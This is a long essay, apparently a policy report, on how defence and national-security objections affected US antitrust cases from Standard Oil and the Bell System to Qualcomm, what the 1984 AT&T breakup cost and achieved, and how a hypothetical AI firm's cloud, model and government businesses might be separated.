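But even then, Standard Oil failed to protect itself by pointing to its war work. It had agreed with the German chemical company IG Farben to stay out of each other's markets. In 1937 it gave IG Farben the process for butyl, a synthetic rubber, and it refused to reveal its process for making synthetic rubber to the US Navy. After Pearl Harbor, Japan cut America off from most of its natural rubber. Roosevelt let Arnold pursue Standard Oil as part of the bargain that suspended other investigations. Standard protested that the suit would disrupt its war production, but it soon signed a consent decree that ended its relations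 with IG Farben and let anyone who asked use the rubber patents for free for the rest of the war.

The moratorium was also temporary. Roosevelt suspended the deadlines for bringing cases, and after the war the department brought many over cartels and price-fixing. A war fought with Maven might similarly pause any case against Maven's suppliers until the war ended, though by then the military would probably depend on them even more.

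### The oil cartel

The oil cartel case shows how a series of smaller concessions can gradually weaken a prosecution. Since the 1920s seven oil companies, five of them American, had divided up markets and fixed prices. President Truman's security advisers opposed prosecution because they thought it would help Soviet propaganda and damage American interests in the Middle East. But there was also a security argument for prosecuting. Aramco, which produced oil in Saudi Arabia, charged the US Navy more than it charged France or Uruguay, and high oil prices made the Marshall Plan, America's aid programme for rebuilding Europe, more expensive. In June 1952 Truman decided that the cartel did more harm than a prosecution would, and ordered a criminal investigation.

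Iran had nationalised its British-run oil industry the year before. The State Department wanted the big oil companies to form a consortium that would get Iranian oil flowing again, and it was awkward to ask for their help while threatening them with criminal charges. Truman therefore reduced the case to a civil one, on condition that the companies hand over the documents prosecutors had demanded. Under Eisenhower the companies agreed to join the consortium, but only if the government gave them antitrust immunity for producing Iranian oil. The Justice Department agreed and dropped its claims about production and refining to avoid contradicting itself.

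The companies received immunity again during the Suez crisis of 1956–57, when Europe needed oil. Their argument also impressed the judge. When prosecutors requested documents from foreign subsidiaries, he asked both sides to get the State Department's view and refused the request until the department approved. Exxon, Gulf and Texaco eventually signed consent decrees. Prosecutors could not reach terms with Mobil and Standard Oil of California, were unwilling to go to trial, and dropped the case against them in 1968.

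None of these decisions ended the case by itself. The case lasted through several crises, and in each one the companies controlled something the government needed, so they could ask for something in return. A suit against a large cloud company would probably take five years or more. If the Pentagon urgently needed secure computing capacity during that time, the company would be in a similar position.

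### Two attempts on the Bell System

The Justice Department tried twice to split up the Bell System, and defence secretaries opposed it both times.

The first suit, in 1949, sought to make AT&T sell Western Electric, which manufactured its telephone equipment. Western Electric was also a defence contractor, and from that year it ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, for the government. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson urged the attorney general to settle the case without splitting the company. The 1956 settlement kept Western Electric in the Bell System and barred the company from entering other businesses, with an exception for government work. AT&T's president called the terms "severe", according to the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting, but was pleased that the links between research, manufacturing and telephone service remained intact.

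Others besides Wilson were pushing against the sale. According to the website History of Computer Communications, Stanley Barnes, the new head of the antitrust division, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to clear as many as he could. His officials suggested to AT&T in private meetings that they might drop their demand for the sale. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephone companies, had also told prosecutors that it saw no need for a sale. According to *The AT&T Case* (Kauper, 2009), the attorney general then agreed the decree with AT&T privately at a resort hotel. Wilson's letter helped AT&T, but it is impossible to tell whether the company would have kept Western Electric without it.

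The settlement was so unpopular that it helped bring about the second suit. A House subcommittee held hearings that damaged the antitrust division's reputation, and some of the division's staff still resented the decree in the 1970s. Kauper, who ran the division by then, thought the decree had been bad for competition because it kept AT&T out of computing. He filed the new suit in November 1974, asking the court to separate Western Electric, the local telephone companies and the long-distance business.

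The AT&T antitrust trial began in January 1981, a few days before Ronald Reagan became president. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told a Senate committee that AT&T's network was the most important one serving the country's strategic forces and that it was "essential that we keep together this one communications network". He had also written to the attorney general asking him to dismiss the case. AT&T's lawyers introduced as evidence a Defense Department paper making the same argument. This angered Judge Harold Greene, who thought the executive branch was interfering. Commerce Department officials worried about competition from Japan. A cabinet task force that excluded the Justice Department recommended that Reagan order the case dropped.

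William Baxter, Reagan's antitrust chief, refused to give way. He believed that AT&T could use the steady profits from its regulated local service to undercut rivals in its unregulated businesses. Accounts differ on who made the decision. O'Keefe writes that Reagan sided with the Justice Department, while the Federal Judicial Center says the decision was left to Baxter. Kauper, who later discussed the case with Baxter, thinks that nearly the whole cabinet, and probably Reagan, wanted to end the case but feared a scandal. James Baker, the White House chief of staff, was worried about the political consequences, and officials remembered the Nixon-era allegations that a lobbyist had influenced an antitrust settlement with the conglomerate ITT.

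The attorney general's role is also disputed. Kauper says William French Smith had recused himself and would otherwise probably have dismissed the case. The Federal Judicial Center says Smith backed Baxter, mainly because other departments were intruding on the Justice Department. Both could be true, since Smith could have withdrawn from the case and still resented the interference. Reagan never ordered a dismissal.

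On 11 September 1981 Greene rejected AT&T's request to throw out the case, writing that the government's evidence showed that the Bell System had broken the law in several ways over many years. Kauper suspects that Greene wanted to strengthen the prosecutors' position inside the administration. The ruling made it harder for the administration to drop the case, because Reagan would have been rescuing a company that a judge had just said was breaking the law. It also helped persuade AT&T that it would probably lose. In January 1982 the company agreed to give up its local telephone companies.

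Four differences might explain why the first suit ended without a sale and the second with a breakup.

The state of the Cold War explains little of the difference between the two cases. The first suit was pending during the Korean War, which may have made Wilson's argument more persuasive. But in 1981 the Soviet Union was fighting in Afghanistan and Reagan was rearming, so Weinberger could also cite many dangers. His claim also concerned the whole communications network, including the part that served nuclear forces, while Wilson was defending a manufacturer.

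The antitrust chiefs mattered more, since Barnes wanted to clear cases while Baxter wanted to win this one. The difference between the presidents is hard to judge because it's unclear how much Reagan did beyond declining to act.

The trial record was probably the most important difference. The first suit never reached trial, so the attorney general could settle it in private without contradicting a judge. By the autumn of 1981 the government had presented its whole case in public and a judge had found it convincing.

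Reagan's handling of the transatlantic air fares case supports this explanation. Liquidators for Laker Airways, a bankrupt British airline, accused its rivals of pricing it out of business, and the Justice Department opened a grand jury investigation. The British government, which was preparing to privatise British Airways, objected and refused to approve American airlines' new discount fares. Reagan ended the investigation in 1984. The president was the same, but this time no judge had yet heard the government's evidence, and an allied government was already retaliating.

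AT&T's consent is another reason to be careful about calling the 1982 settlement a plain defeat for the Pentagon. The company chose which parts to give up, and it kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and the long-distance network, partly because they were its most valuable businesses. AT&T therefore still had the manufacturer and the laboratory that Wilson had wanted to protect, but the single network that Weinberger had wanted to preserve was split up.

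### In front of a judge

Security arguments seem to work better on presidents and prosecutors than on judges. In a 1978 case about engineers' fees, the Supreme Court held that courts should judge a restriction by its effect on competition rather than by whether it serves the public in some other way. A Pentagon advisory board reported in 1994 that no court had allowed an otherwise illegal defence merger on the ground that national security outweighed the harm to competition.

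That record may exaggerate judges' resistance, though, because until 1994 the Pentagon did not take formal positions on mergers. A formal objection might carry more weight. The FTC thought so in 2006, when the Pentagon opposed a case against the United Launch Alliance and the agency doubted that it could win.

The FTC met opposition on national security grounds in its suit against Qualcomm, which designs modem chips for mobile phones. The FTC accused the company in 2017 of using its patents and its chip supply to exclude rivals, and in 2019 a trial judge ordered it to change its licensing practices worldwide. Qualcomm asked the appeals court to suspend the order while it appealed. The Justice Department supported the company, an unusual step against another federal agency. Officials from the Defense and Energy departments argued that weakening Qualcomm would damage national security, because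 the United States needed the company to compete with China in 5G.

The appeals court suspended the order, citing the security departments' warnings and the disagreement inside the government. The Justice Department later argued that the trial judge should have considered national security before choosing a remedy. The FTC replied that if the government wanted to support Qualcomm, it should use other policies rather than let the company break antitrust law.

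The OECD's 2026 paper on national security and competition notes that the appeals court ruled for Qualcomm in 2020 on ordinary antitrust grounds and did not rely on the security argument. O'Keefe wrote before that ruling and could not yet say what the argument would achieve. Qualcomm used it to delay enforcement of an order for about a year. It is unknown whether the argument would have protected the company if the court had found that it broke the law.

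The Qualcomm case is only an indirect guide to breakups, because the FTC wanted to change the company's conduct, not its structure. But it does show why security officials might end up in court. The FTC was then independent of the president, so the Pentagon could not get the case dropped by persuading the White House. Private companies and state governments can also bring antitrust suits, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that they can ask for divestiture. If a president ended a federal case against Google, a case brought by the states could continue.

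In March 2025 Google urged the Justice Department to drop its plan to break up the company, arguing that the proposals would harm the American economy and national security. The department dropped only its demand about Google's AI holdings, and gave a different reason. The judges in both Google cases later refused to order a sale, for reasons that had little to do with national security.

Security had a narrower influence on the search judgment, which allows a competitor to receive Google's search data only if the competitor poses no risk to national security. This condition addresses much of the worry about a second Xerox, in which American technology goes to a foreign rival, without exempting Google from sharing.

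### Testing a security claim

The 2026 OECD paper sets out three questions for companies that defend their conduct on security grounds. What precise risk does the conduct address? How does the conduct reduce that risk in a way that also benefits competition, for example by making supply more reliable? Does it go further than necessary in scope, duration or the companies it affects?

The questions also apply to a company that resists a breakup. Suppose Google argued that selling its cloud business would endanger classified systems. Google would have to name the systems and explain why common ownership protects them. It might say that one team of engineers can trace a fault from the data centre to the model. The court could then ask whether a contract requiring both companies to support those systems for several years would protect them equally well. If so, the argument would justify the contract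 but not keeping Google whole.

Claims about geopolitics are harder to test this way. The OECD thinks competition authorities should leave a claim to the government or to specialist security bodies if it depends on strategic rivalry and can't be expressed as an effect on a market. BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, also wants to keep security reviews separate from competition cases. In its contribution to an OECD meeting in June, it warned that secret reasoning undermines judicial review and that the political weight of "security" protects decisions from challenge. Separating the two would keep untested claims out of court, but it would also move them to places where companies and the public have less chance to contest them. For example, Weinberger's task force met without the Justice Department.

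When authorities choose remedies, the OECD asks them to distinguish protecting a firm from protecting the system that relies on it. A breakup that gives the government more suppliers may weaken the firm but make the system more resilient. The OECD also recommends consulting security bodies early, because their rules can limit who may buy the business, and checking afterwards whether the predicted harm occurred. It cites AT&T as a case where it did not.

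A settlement between the European Commission and the Italian energy company ENI shows why the choice of buyer matters. ENI agreed to sell its shares in international gas pipelines, and the Italian economy ministry stressed that one of them, TAG, was strategically important. A state-controlled company bought some of the assets. The Commission accepted the buyer as independent, but its links to ENI later raised doubts. The security concern did not stop the separation but may have made it less complete. The buyer of a cloud business that holds American military secrets would also have to satisfy security officials, and the few companies able to do so might include Google's largest rivals.

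EU law makes security objections harder to use. According to the EU's contribution to the June OECD meeting, governments can depart from the ordinary rules on public-security grounds only when there is a real and serious threat to a basic interest of society, and economic aims alone do not qualify. A claim that a breakup would weaken a national champion would probably fail that test, while a claim that it would stop a particular military system from working might pass.

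### Veto or bargaining weight

The American defence department has no general veto over breakups, as the AT&T case showed. Its influence is closer to bargaining power, though the president can turn it into a veto when the Justice Department brings the case. Roosevelt did this in most cases during the Second World War, and Reagan did it in the Laker investigation. Truman and Eisenhower did not go as far, but the oil companies still received immunity and faced narrower charges.

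Security objections carry much more weight before a suit is filed than after. Before a suit, the Pentagon can object privately, and nobody has to explain why the Justice Department didn't file. After a judge has found the evidence convincing, the president has to overrule the prosecutors in public to stop the case. If the plaintiff is a U.S. state, he may not be able to stop it. A government that expects the Pentagon to object therefore has reason to consult it early about how to divide the firm, and to make sure the president supports the case before filing.

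The Pentagon might also favour a breakup. In 2015, after Lockheed Martin bought the helicopter maker Sikorsky, it thought the antitrust agencies were too lenient and proposed a power to block defence mergers itself. It withdrew the plan after the agencies replied that existing rules were flexible enough. Today it is trying to avoid relying on one AI vendor, so it might welcome a remedy that gave it a second source of secure computing. It would have more reason to resist a breakup that only separated the cloud from the model, because it would have to renew accreditations without gaining a supplier.

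No American court has yet heard a Pentagon objection to the breakup of an AI firm. If one does, officials will easily show that the Pentagon's Maven system is important, but that alone would not justify keeping its suppliers intact. They would have to show that Maven could not keep working if separate companies owned the model and the cloud, and it has already run on models from companies that Palantir does not own.

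## How the Bell System was taken apart and what the transition cost

The Defense Department once made a similar claim about the Bell System. In June 1981 its officials wrote that a breakup would have "a serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect" on the telephone network, and that no contract could make up for losing the one company that planned and ran it. The prediction appears in Bolling's *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (1983), a National Defense University study. Bolling, an army colonel with long experience in military communications, finished the study four months before the split, so his account of the aftermath is also a forecast. Because the breakup went ahead, such forecasts can be compared with what happened.

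### Where the line fell

In 1974 the Bell System's revenue equalled 1.7 per cent of American GDP, compared with 1.3 per cent for Apple and 0.9 per cent for Alphabet in 2020, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). Its 22 local companies provided more than 85 per cent of local telephone service, and its Long Lines division had a similar share of the long-distance market. Its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, made 82 per cent of the country's telephone equipment. American Heritage's *Breaking the Connection* (1985) puts the Bell System's total assets at $150 billion on the last day of 1983, more than those of General Motors, Ford, General Electric, IBM, Xerox and Coca-Cola combined.

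The Justice Department's complaint centred on AT&T's control of local telephone networks. A rival long-distance company such as MCI could reach customers only through their local telephone company, and a rival telephone maker needed that company's permission to connect its phones. AT&T owned most of the local companies, so it could shut its rivals out. It may also have had a motive, since regulators held down local rates and left more room for profit elsewhere. MCI's chairman complained that some of his customers had to dial 22 digits to make a call.

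Regulators had spent decades ordering AT&T to treat its rivals better. The settlement instead required AT&T to divest its local companies, so that they no longer had a sister company to favour. To keep them from acquiring one, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), usually called the Modified Final Judgment, also imposed a line-of-business restriction that barred them from selling long-distance or information services and from manufacturing equipment.

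The government had originally wanted to separate Western Electric and Bell Labs too. Baxter dropped that demand in return for AT&T giving up the local companies, and agreed to lift the 1956 decree's limits on the businesses AT&T could enter. AT&T lost about three-quarters of its assets, but it could now sell computers. Kauper admits he had no complete plan for the industry when he filed the case. The dividing line was therefore partly the result of a bargain, but it fell where rivals said AT&T was blocking them.

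### From settlement to split

Bolling gives most of the dates up to the split, and the decree sets the later ones.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 January 1982 | AT&T and the Justice Department announce the settlement |
| 19 February 1982 | AT&T proposes to group its 22 local companies into seven regions |
| 11 August 1982 | Judge Harold Greene says he will approve the settlement if the parties change it |
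| 24 August 1982 | Greene enters the decree, which allows 18 months for the split |
| 16 December 1982 | AT&T files its reorganisation plan |
| 28 February 1983 | The Supreme Court affirms the decree |
| 8 July 1983 | Greene approves the plan, with changes |
| 1 January 1984 | The local companies leave AT&T |
| September 1984 to September 1986 | The local companies phase in equal access for rival long-distance carriers |
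| 1 September 1987 | AT&T's duty to give the local companies priority support ends |

Baxter expected Greene simply to sign the settlement, but Greene asked for comments under the Tunney Act, which requires a court to check that an antitrust settlement is in the public interest. He received more than 600, filling over 8,500 pages. He then gave the parties 15 days to accept his changes or go back to trial. AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, discussed these terms the next evening on the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report (*AT&T Breakup*), and the parties later accepted them.

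Most of Greene's changes strengthened the local companies. He let them sell telephones, though not make them, and gave them the Yellow Pages, which brought in about $3 billion a year. Tim Wirth, who chaired the House telecommunications subcommittee, said on the programme that losing the directories would have added $1.57 to every monthly bill in Colorado. Greene also limited the debt of most of the new companies to about 45 per cent of their capital, so that AT&T could not load them with its own borrowing. He required AT&T, which was writing the reorganisation plan, to get his approval before carrying it out.

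AT&T had started planning before the court approved anything. Six study groups, each headed by the president of a local company, worked on different parts of the split. They drew seven roughly equal regions, each with assets of about $16 billion to $22 billion and between 98,000 and 137,000 employees. AT&T filed the 471-page plan two months early. Critics sent Greene at least 46 filings against it, and AT&T amended it 36 times. Meanwhile, a group of states appealed against the decree because it took decisions about local telephone companies away from state regulators, but the Supreme Court sided with Greene. Greene gave final approval in August 1983, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AT and T Divestiture*.

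For six months from the end of June 1983, the parts of the company that were about to separate operated as though they already had, so faults in the plan could show up while one management could still correct them.

The decree gave the local companies more time to provide equal access, meaning connections for rival carriers as good as AT&T's, because many of their exchanges needed new equipment. They had to start by September 1984, cover at least a third of their lines by September 1985, and offer equal access at any exchange on request by September 1986, with exceptions for small exchanges and old switches. Customers could then choose a long-distance company and reach it without dialling extra digits.

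The court's work continued after the breakup. In 1985 Greene was considering whether AT&T should let the local companies use its database temporarily, so that other carriers could offer toll-free 800 numbers. In 1990 Judge Harry Edwards wrote that an appeals court was "again" reviewing one of Greene's interpretations of the decree. Later, in its *Motion of the United States for a Modification of the Decree*, the U.S. Department of Justice asked Greene to let Ameritech, the Midwestern regional company, try selling long-distance service in a limited area. Separation is easier to police than a rule about conduct, but this decree still needed a judge's supervision for more than a decade, partly because it restricted what the separated companies could sell.

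### Dividing the equipment, staff and patents

AT&T had built one network, and much of its equipment carried both local and long-distance calls. The decree ruled out joint ownership. Shared equipment went to a local company if its use was mostly local, and whichever company did not get it could lease capacity.

The parties also had to value every asset, because regulators used those values to set telephone rates. One AT&T planner called valuing each item "absolutely impossible", so the company sampled types of equipment and checked some of the results on site. State officials worried that AT&T had a reason to shift costs onto the regulated companies. AT&T kept the telephones already in people's homes.

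Staff were hard to divide because each person who went to a local company was a loss to AT&T. The same planner thought that where the software designers went might decide how well the new firms did between 1985 and 1990. A strike in August 1983 added to the difficulty. AT&T's employees walked out for almost a month, and the company agreed to higher wages and new job protections.

Some specialists served all the local companies, and splitting them into seven teams would have been wasteful. The plan therefore moved almost 9,000 people from AT&T's headquarters, Western Electric and Bell Labs into an engineering and services company that the seven regional companies owned jointly. It was first called the Central Services Organization and later Bell Communications Research, or Bellcore. It kept technical standards uniform and ran the national numbering plan. Greene allowed it even though critics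 objected to its budget of about $700 million a year and suspected that AT&T would use it to keep control.

AT&T kept its patents but had to license them free of charge to the local companies, including any patents issued in the five years after the split. The local companies could pass these rights on to other suppliers for work on local service, so they could buy equipment elsewhere without risking a patent suit from AT&T. The decree also ended the contracts under which the local companies bought services from AT&T and equipment from Western Electric. Until September 1987, though, AT&T had to give priority to their requests for research, manufacturing and other help.

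Greene gave the Bell name and logo to the local companies, so AT&T had to rename its new equipment business, American Bell, after spending more than $30 million advertising it.

### What the decree did for the state

The Modified Final Judgment has one sentence on national security, which requires the local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergency needs through a central organisation. Before the split, the Pentagon or the White House could call AT&T, which could give orders to its local companies. Afterwards, officials with an urgent problem might have had to call several companies, none of which could direct the others.

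That sentence did not mention staff, money or authority, and the Pentagon complained about the omission in April 1982. The Justice Department devoted about a third of a page to security in its 142-page response to the public comments. But Greene agreed that the proposal committed no resources, left the funding unclear and did not settle how far the contact point could instruct the local companies. He said he would look for answers in AT&T's plan.

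Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary who had tried to stop the case, now worked on the details. Two days before the settlement became public, Brown had assured him that it would provide for national security. In October 1982 Weinberger wrote to ask how the plan was coming along, and four weeks later AT&T executives briefed officials at the Pentagon. The plan that AT&T filed in December was much more specific than the decree. It put the contact point inside the shared engineering company and gave it:

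- experienced staff in New Jersey and Washington, with at least six months of training on the job
- a national alert centre that never closed, linked to a similar centre in each local company
- contracts that let it assign the local companies' people and equipment in an emergency
- an annual budget that the regional companies could not withdraw.

The Pentagon asked for five further assurances, such as clearer authority over the local companies and the right to include them in military exercises. AT&T added these assurances in the spring of 1983. Defence and antitrust lawyers also agreed on a definition of an emergency, which included enemy attacks, natural disasters and any request that a senior commander certified could not wait.

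A court judgment against AT&T could not bind MCI or the roughly 1,500 independent local telephone companies. The Pentagon wanted a law that would let the president call on all of them, but Congress did not pass one. The Pentagon relied instead on the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of company executives who advised the president. In 1983 the committee was designing a way for the companies to coordinate with one another and with the government. The result was the National Coordinating Center, which opened in January 1984 with company and government staff working in the same place.

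### What the military had to put back together

The Pentagon leased more than 150,000 circuits in peacetime. Some of the most important ran from the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled nuclear bombers and missiles, to every base where crews waited for orders to launch. General Bennie Davis, who ran the command, called communications "my number-one priority, my number-one worry, and my number-one concern." AT&T had managed these circuits end to end for years. After the split, a circuit between two bases might depend on a terminal from one supplier, the wires of two local companies and a long-distance carrier between them.

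Bolling worried most that nobody would feel responsible for the whole circuit. Technicians who looked after equipment for another company might neglect its backup batteries, or leave a broken connection for the other side to find. He also thought the military had relied on AT&T more than it realised. Bell engineers had often helped officers who forgot to order a circuit in time, and had worked out technical details that customers would now have to specify themselves. The Pentagon had too few engineers to take over this work, and industry was hiring away its best ones.

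The Pentagon paid companies to coordinate its circuits. Its leasing office had them compete for the job of managing each circuit from end to end. The winner would arrange all the pieces and send a single bill, from which the office would deduct charges for any time the circuit was out of service. Each circuit again had a single manager of sorts, though Bolling pointed out that a broker who owned only part of a circuit had less power to get it repaired than an owner of the whole.

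The rules also put AT&T and its former companies at a disadvantage. If the Pentagon hired AT&T's long-distance company as manager, officials first had to choose the equipment supplier themselves. If they hired a Bell local company, they had to choose the long-distance carrier as well. MCI faced no such restriction, although it had less experience of emergencies. The restrictions protected competition but burdened the military, and that burden came from the line-of-business rules rather than the change of ownership.

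Bolling did not think the damage had to last. He wanted new standards, better-trained staff and a law covering all carriers. General Richard Lawrence, the university's president, wrote in the foreword that the competitive market might eventually give the military better communications than it had ever had.

### What the transition cost

The total cost is hard to separate from AT&T's ordinary spending on a network that was changing anyway. By one estimate, the two sides spent $365 million on the lawsuit after the trial began. AT&T also wrote about $5.5 billion off the value of its assets in 1983, almost as much as its profit for the year. This was an accounting loss, not money spent on the breakup, and much of it reflected the prospect of competition. In March 1983 the credit-rating agency Moody's took away the Bell companies' top rating because of the split, and the downgrade threatened to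 make borrowing more expensive.

Households worried mostly about local rates. AT&T executives had said these might double or triple, because long-distance callers had been paying part of the cost of local service, a subsidy of about $10.7 billion a year. The FCC planned to shift some of this cost to households through a monthly charge of $2 in 1984, rising to $4 in 1986. After protests from Congress, the charge began at $1 in 1985 and reached $3.50 in 1989. Bolling feared that higher local bills would make poorer people give up their telephones. But the share of American households with a telephone rose from about 91 per cent in late 1983 to about 93 per cent in 1990.

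Customers might also have to buy a telephone, choose a long-distance company and pay separate bills, and when a line went dead it was not always obvious whom to call. Some of this came from an FCC ruling that had taken the supply of new telephones away from the local companies a year before the split. When the Mississippi flooded homes in Louisiana in January 1983, the local Bell company could not replace many of the ruined telephones because it had already run out. The Pentagon also had to deal with the ruling and the breakup at once, so the breakup did not cause every problem the Pentagon blamed on it.

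### Prices, competition and research

Telephones became cheaper once people could buy them from any manufacturer, and long-distance charges fell as competition increased, according to *Monopoly Unveiled* (2024), which compares telecoms breakups in the United States and Mexico. Some of the fall in long-distance prices came from moving the subsidy onto local bills, so the drop overstates what customers gained. AT&T's loss of market share is clearer. Its share of the long-distance business fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to about half by the mid-1990s. Bolling had expected AT&T's rivals to win 25 to 30 per cent within five years, and by 1989 they had about a third.

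The equipment market changed even faster. The local companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 per cent in 1986, according to research that Watzinger and Schnitzer cite. The number of companies making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. The local companies could have kept buying from Western Electric if its products had been the best value, so the drop is good evidence that ownership had influenced their purchases.

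The largest uncertainty in 1982 was what would happen to Bell Labs, whose researchers had won several Nobel Prizes. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents before and after the settlement in technologies where the Bell System had been active and in similar ones where it had not. American inventors filed 19 per cent more patents a year in the Bell technologies than the comparison would predict, or about 1,065 extra a year between 1982 and 1990. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a range of 7 to 31 per cent.

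The Bell companies filed about 24 per cent fewer patents than they otherwise would have, a loss of around 107 a year, but their number of top inventions did not fall. Other companies' additional patents outnumbered those lost by roughly ten to one. These companies also worked on a wider range of ideas, and the number of technical subcategories in which anyone filed a patent rose by about 9 per cent relative to the comparison group.

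A patent shows only that someone invented something new, not that it was useful or that anyone sold it. Companies might also have begun patenting more of what they already did. Watzinger and Schnitzer doubt this because research spending in the industry also jumped after the breakup, and they found it unlikely that changes in patent law or regulation explained the rise in patenting. They found a similar increase, about 15 per cent, in oil technologies after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. But they warn that a breakup has potentially enormous costs, and that governments should order one only if less intrusive measures can't achieve the same benefits.

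Their results end in 1990, so they don't show what happened to Bell Labs after that. In 1996 AT&T chose to split itself again and put most of the laboratory into Lucent, an equipment maker that the French company Alcatel bought ten years later. Nokia bought the combined firm in 2016. America's lack of a large telecoms equipment maker, which some people blame on the breakup, is partly a result of Lucent's decline. The 1984 split contributed to that decline by taking away Western Electric's guaranteed customers, but Lucent also made its own mistakes in the boom of the late 1990s.

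### Two readings of the security record

According to the OECD, evidence from after the breakup shows that the remedy did not weaken the network's resilience or national security, and that it helped new companies and technologies emerge. The patent and equipment figures support its claim about entry and innovation, but its claim about resilience has weaker support because the documents it cites for the AT&T example all date from before the split.

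Later events fit the OECD's view fairly well. On 15 January 1990 a software fault blocked about half of the calls on AT&T's long-distance network for nine hours. The fault was in AT&T's switches, so a single owner would not have prevented it. Customers who knew the right access code could still call through MCI or Sprint, which would have been much harder when almost every long-distance call went over one network. One outage cannot show that the network as a whole became more reliable, but it does show the benefit of having more than one network, which the Pentagon's 1981 paper left out.

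The government and the companies took steps to avoid the harm that officials had warned about. They built an alert centre, kept thousands of engineers together in a shared company, hired managers for military circuits and created a place for rival carriers to coordinate. The Pentagon had predicted that joint network planning would eventually almost disappear. That planning may have survived because the Pentagon complained loudly enough for Greene and AT&T to provide for it. The absence of a disaster therefore does not prove that the warnings were baseless, but it is strong evidence against officials' conclusion that the government should drop the case and their claim that no contract could replace a single owner.

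### How the pieces came back together

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the decree and let the regional companies sell long-distance service once they had opened their local networks to competitors. The companies were already planning to merge. Southwestern Bell, by then called SBC, bought the Pacific and Midwestern regional companies in 1997 and 1999. It bought its former parent AT&T in 2005, took the AT&T name, and added BellSouth the next year. The New York and mid-Atlantic companies combined in 1997 and later became Verizon. Qwest, a newer long-distance carrier, bought the seventh company, US West, in 2000.

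The seven regional Bell companies later merged into three, all of which sold both local and long-distance service, but the mergers did not bring back the old monopoly. AT&T and Verizon compete for mobile customers across the country, and cable companies sell telephone service over their own wires. The separation lasted long enough for MCI, Sprint and hundreds of equipment makers to grow while the local companies had no reason to block them. Because the separation eventually ended, a government that wanted the same result with one of its own suppliers would need merger control after the decree expired.

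### Why it worked

Several things that helped were in place before anyone wrote a decree, and a court could not easily have created them:

- The local companies already existed as corporations, with their own managers, territories and state regulators. AT&T had to divide the services they shared, but it did not have to invent the companies.
- Engineers could define the boundary. Long-distance carriers connected to each local network at a known point, and technical standards described what passed between them.
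- Each part could support itself. The local companies had a regulated monopoly and steady income, and AT&T had the long-distance business.

The settlement and the people who carried it out supplied the rest:

- AT&T agreed to the split and planned it. Its managers knew the network far better than the court did, and they had a reason to finish, because the company could then enter new markets.
- Nobody had to find a buyer. AT&T's shareholders, more than three million of them, received shares in the seven regional companies. Brazil's experience shows how much this can matter. In 2019 the state oil company Petrobras agreed to sell refineries to settle a competition case, but it struggled to find suitable buyers. The competition authority extended the deadlines and in 2024 let it keep some of the assets.
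- One judge set a deadline, approved the plan and stayed to settle disputes. AT&T could not wait for him to lose interest.
- The parts went on helping one another for a few years, through AT&T's support, patent licences, leases and the shared engineering company.
- The military's needs became the job of a particular office, with staff and a budget, before the old arrangement ended. The Pentagon secured this by negotiating over the plan after it had lost the argument over the breakup.

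## Whether an AI firm can be cut into working parts

An AI firm has few ready-made parts like the Bell System's local companies. No court has yet broken up an AI firm, so a hypothetical example is the easiest way to see what would happen if one did.

Calder, a hypothetical AI firm, trains a frontier model and rents out computing power from groups of data centres called cloud regions, some of which security officials have accredited for secret work. It also sells agents, programs that use the model for tasks such as checking benefit claims or sorting intelligence reports, and posts engineers in ministries to keep the agents running. A chip maker owns 30 per cent of Calder's shares.

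A court or legislature could separate the cloud from the model, the model from the applications, the government business from the commercial business, or the chip maker from Calder. The AI Now Institute has proposed versions of all of these except the government split.

### What a court could copy

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so a court could give two successor firms the same model, each with a license to use and change it. Calder's other assets would be harder to share.

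| Asset | What a court could do | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy them for both successors | A copy stops improving unless its owner can train a new version |
| Training cluster (the linked chips that train the model) | Give it to one successor and let the other rent time | With half the chips, the same training run takes about twice as long |
| Research team | Assign people to one successor or the other | Researchers can resign, and rivals would be hiring |
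| Safety testing | Leave it with one successor or set up a jointly owned company | Both successors need tests before each release |
| Cleared engineers | Move them with the contracts they serve | They cannot do classified work until their new employer has its own clearance |

A jointly owned testing company would resemble Bellcore, the engineering firm that the regional telephone companies shared. Its staff would see both successors' unreleased models, so the company would need strict rules about what they could pass on.

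Copying the weights helps only for a while, because models become outdated. Suppose both successors start with Calder 5, and a year later the one with the cluster and the researchers releases Calder 6. The other can still adjust Calder 5 fairly cheaply for particular tasks, but it can't build an equivalent of Calder 6. Its agents would keep doing the same work while its competitors' agents improved. Attackers would also keep finding new ways around the old model's safeguards, so the firm would need people who could retrain the model to resist them.

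The weaker successor would therefore probably buy Calder 6 from its former sister company. A court could order a licence covering every model released in the next five years, much as AT&T had to license its later patents to the local companies. But when the licence ran out, the weaker successor would be in the same position unless it had built its own training capacity.

It could also use another company's model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 150,000 published models that developers have derived from Qwen, a family whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. Many firms evidently build on models they could not have trained. Western security officials would be unlikely to approve a Chinese model for secret work, but OpenAI also publishes the weights of some of its models. These are not its flagship models, so they would suit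 some of Calder's government customers better than others.

### Separating the cloud from the model

In this split, Calder Cloud would get the data centres and the staff who run them, and Calder Models would get the weights, the researchers and the agents. The accredited regions would stay where they are, with the same operators, so ministries would not have to move their data. Ministries could later change models without changing data centres.

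Both companies would need the training cluster. It consists of data centres, so it would naturally go to Calder Cloud, which would earn rent from it. Calder Models would be the main loser from the split, because it could not train Calder 6 without the cluster and would lose the cloud profits that had helped pay for training.

The European Commission's settlement with Italy's ENI involved a similar division. ENI sold gas in Italy and had stakes in three of the pipelines that brought gas there: TAG through Austria, TENP through Germany and Transitgas through Switzerland. It could have earned more from the pipelines by carrying rivals' gas, but Lexgo explains that it stood to gain more by keeping those rivals out of the Italian market. ENI promised to sell all three stakes, and the Commission made that promise binding in September 2010.

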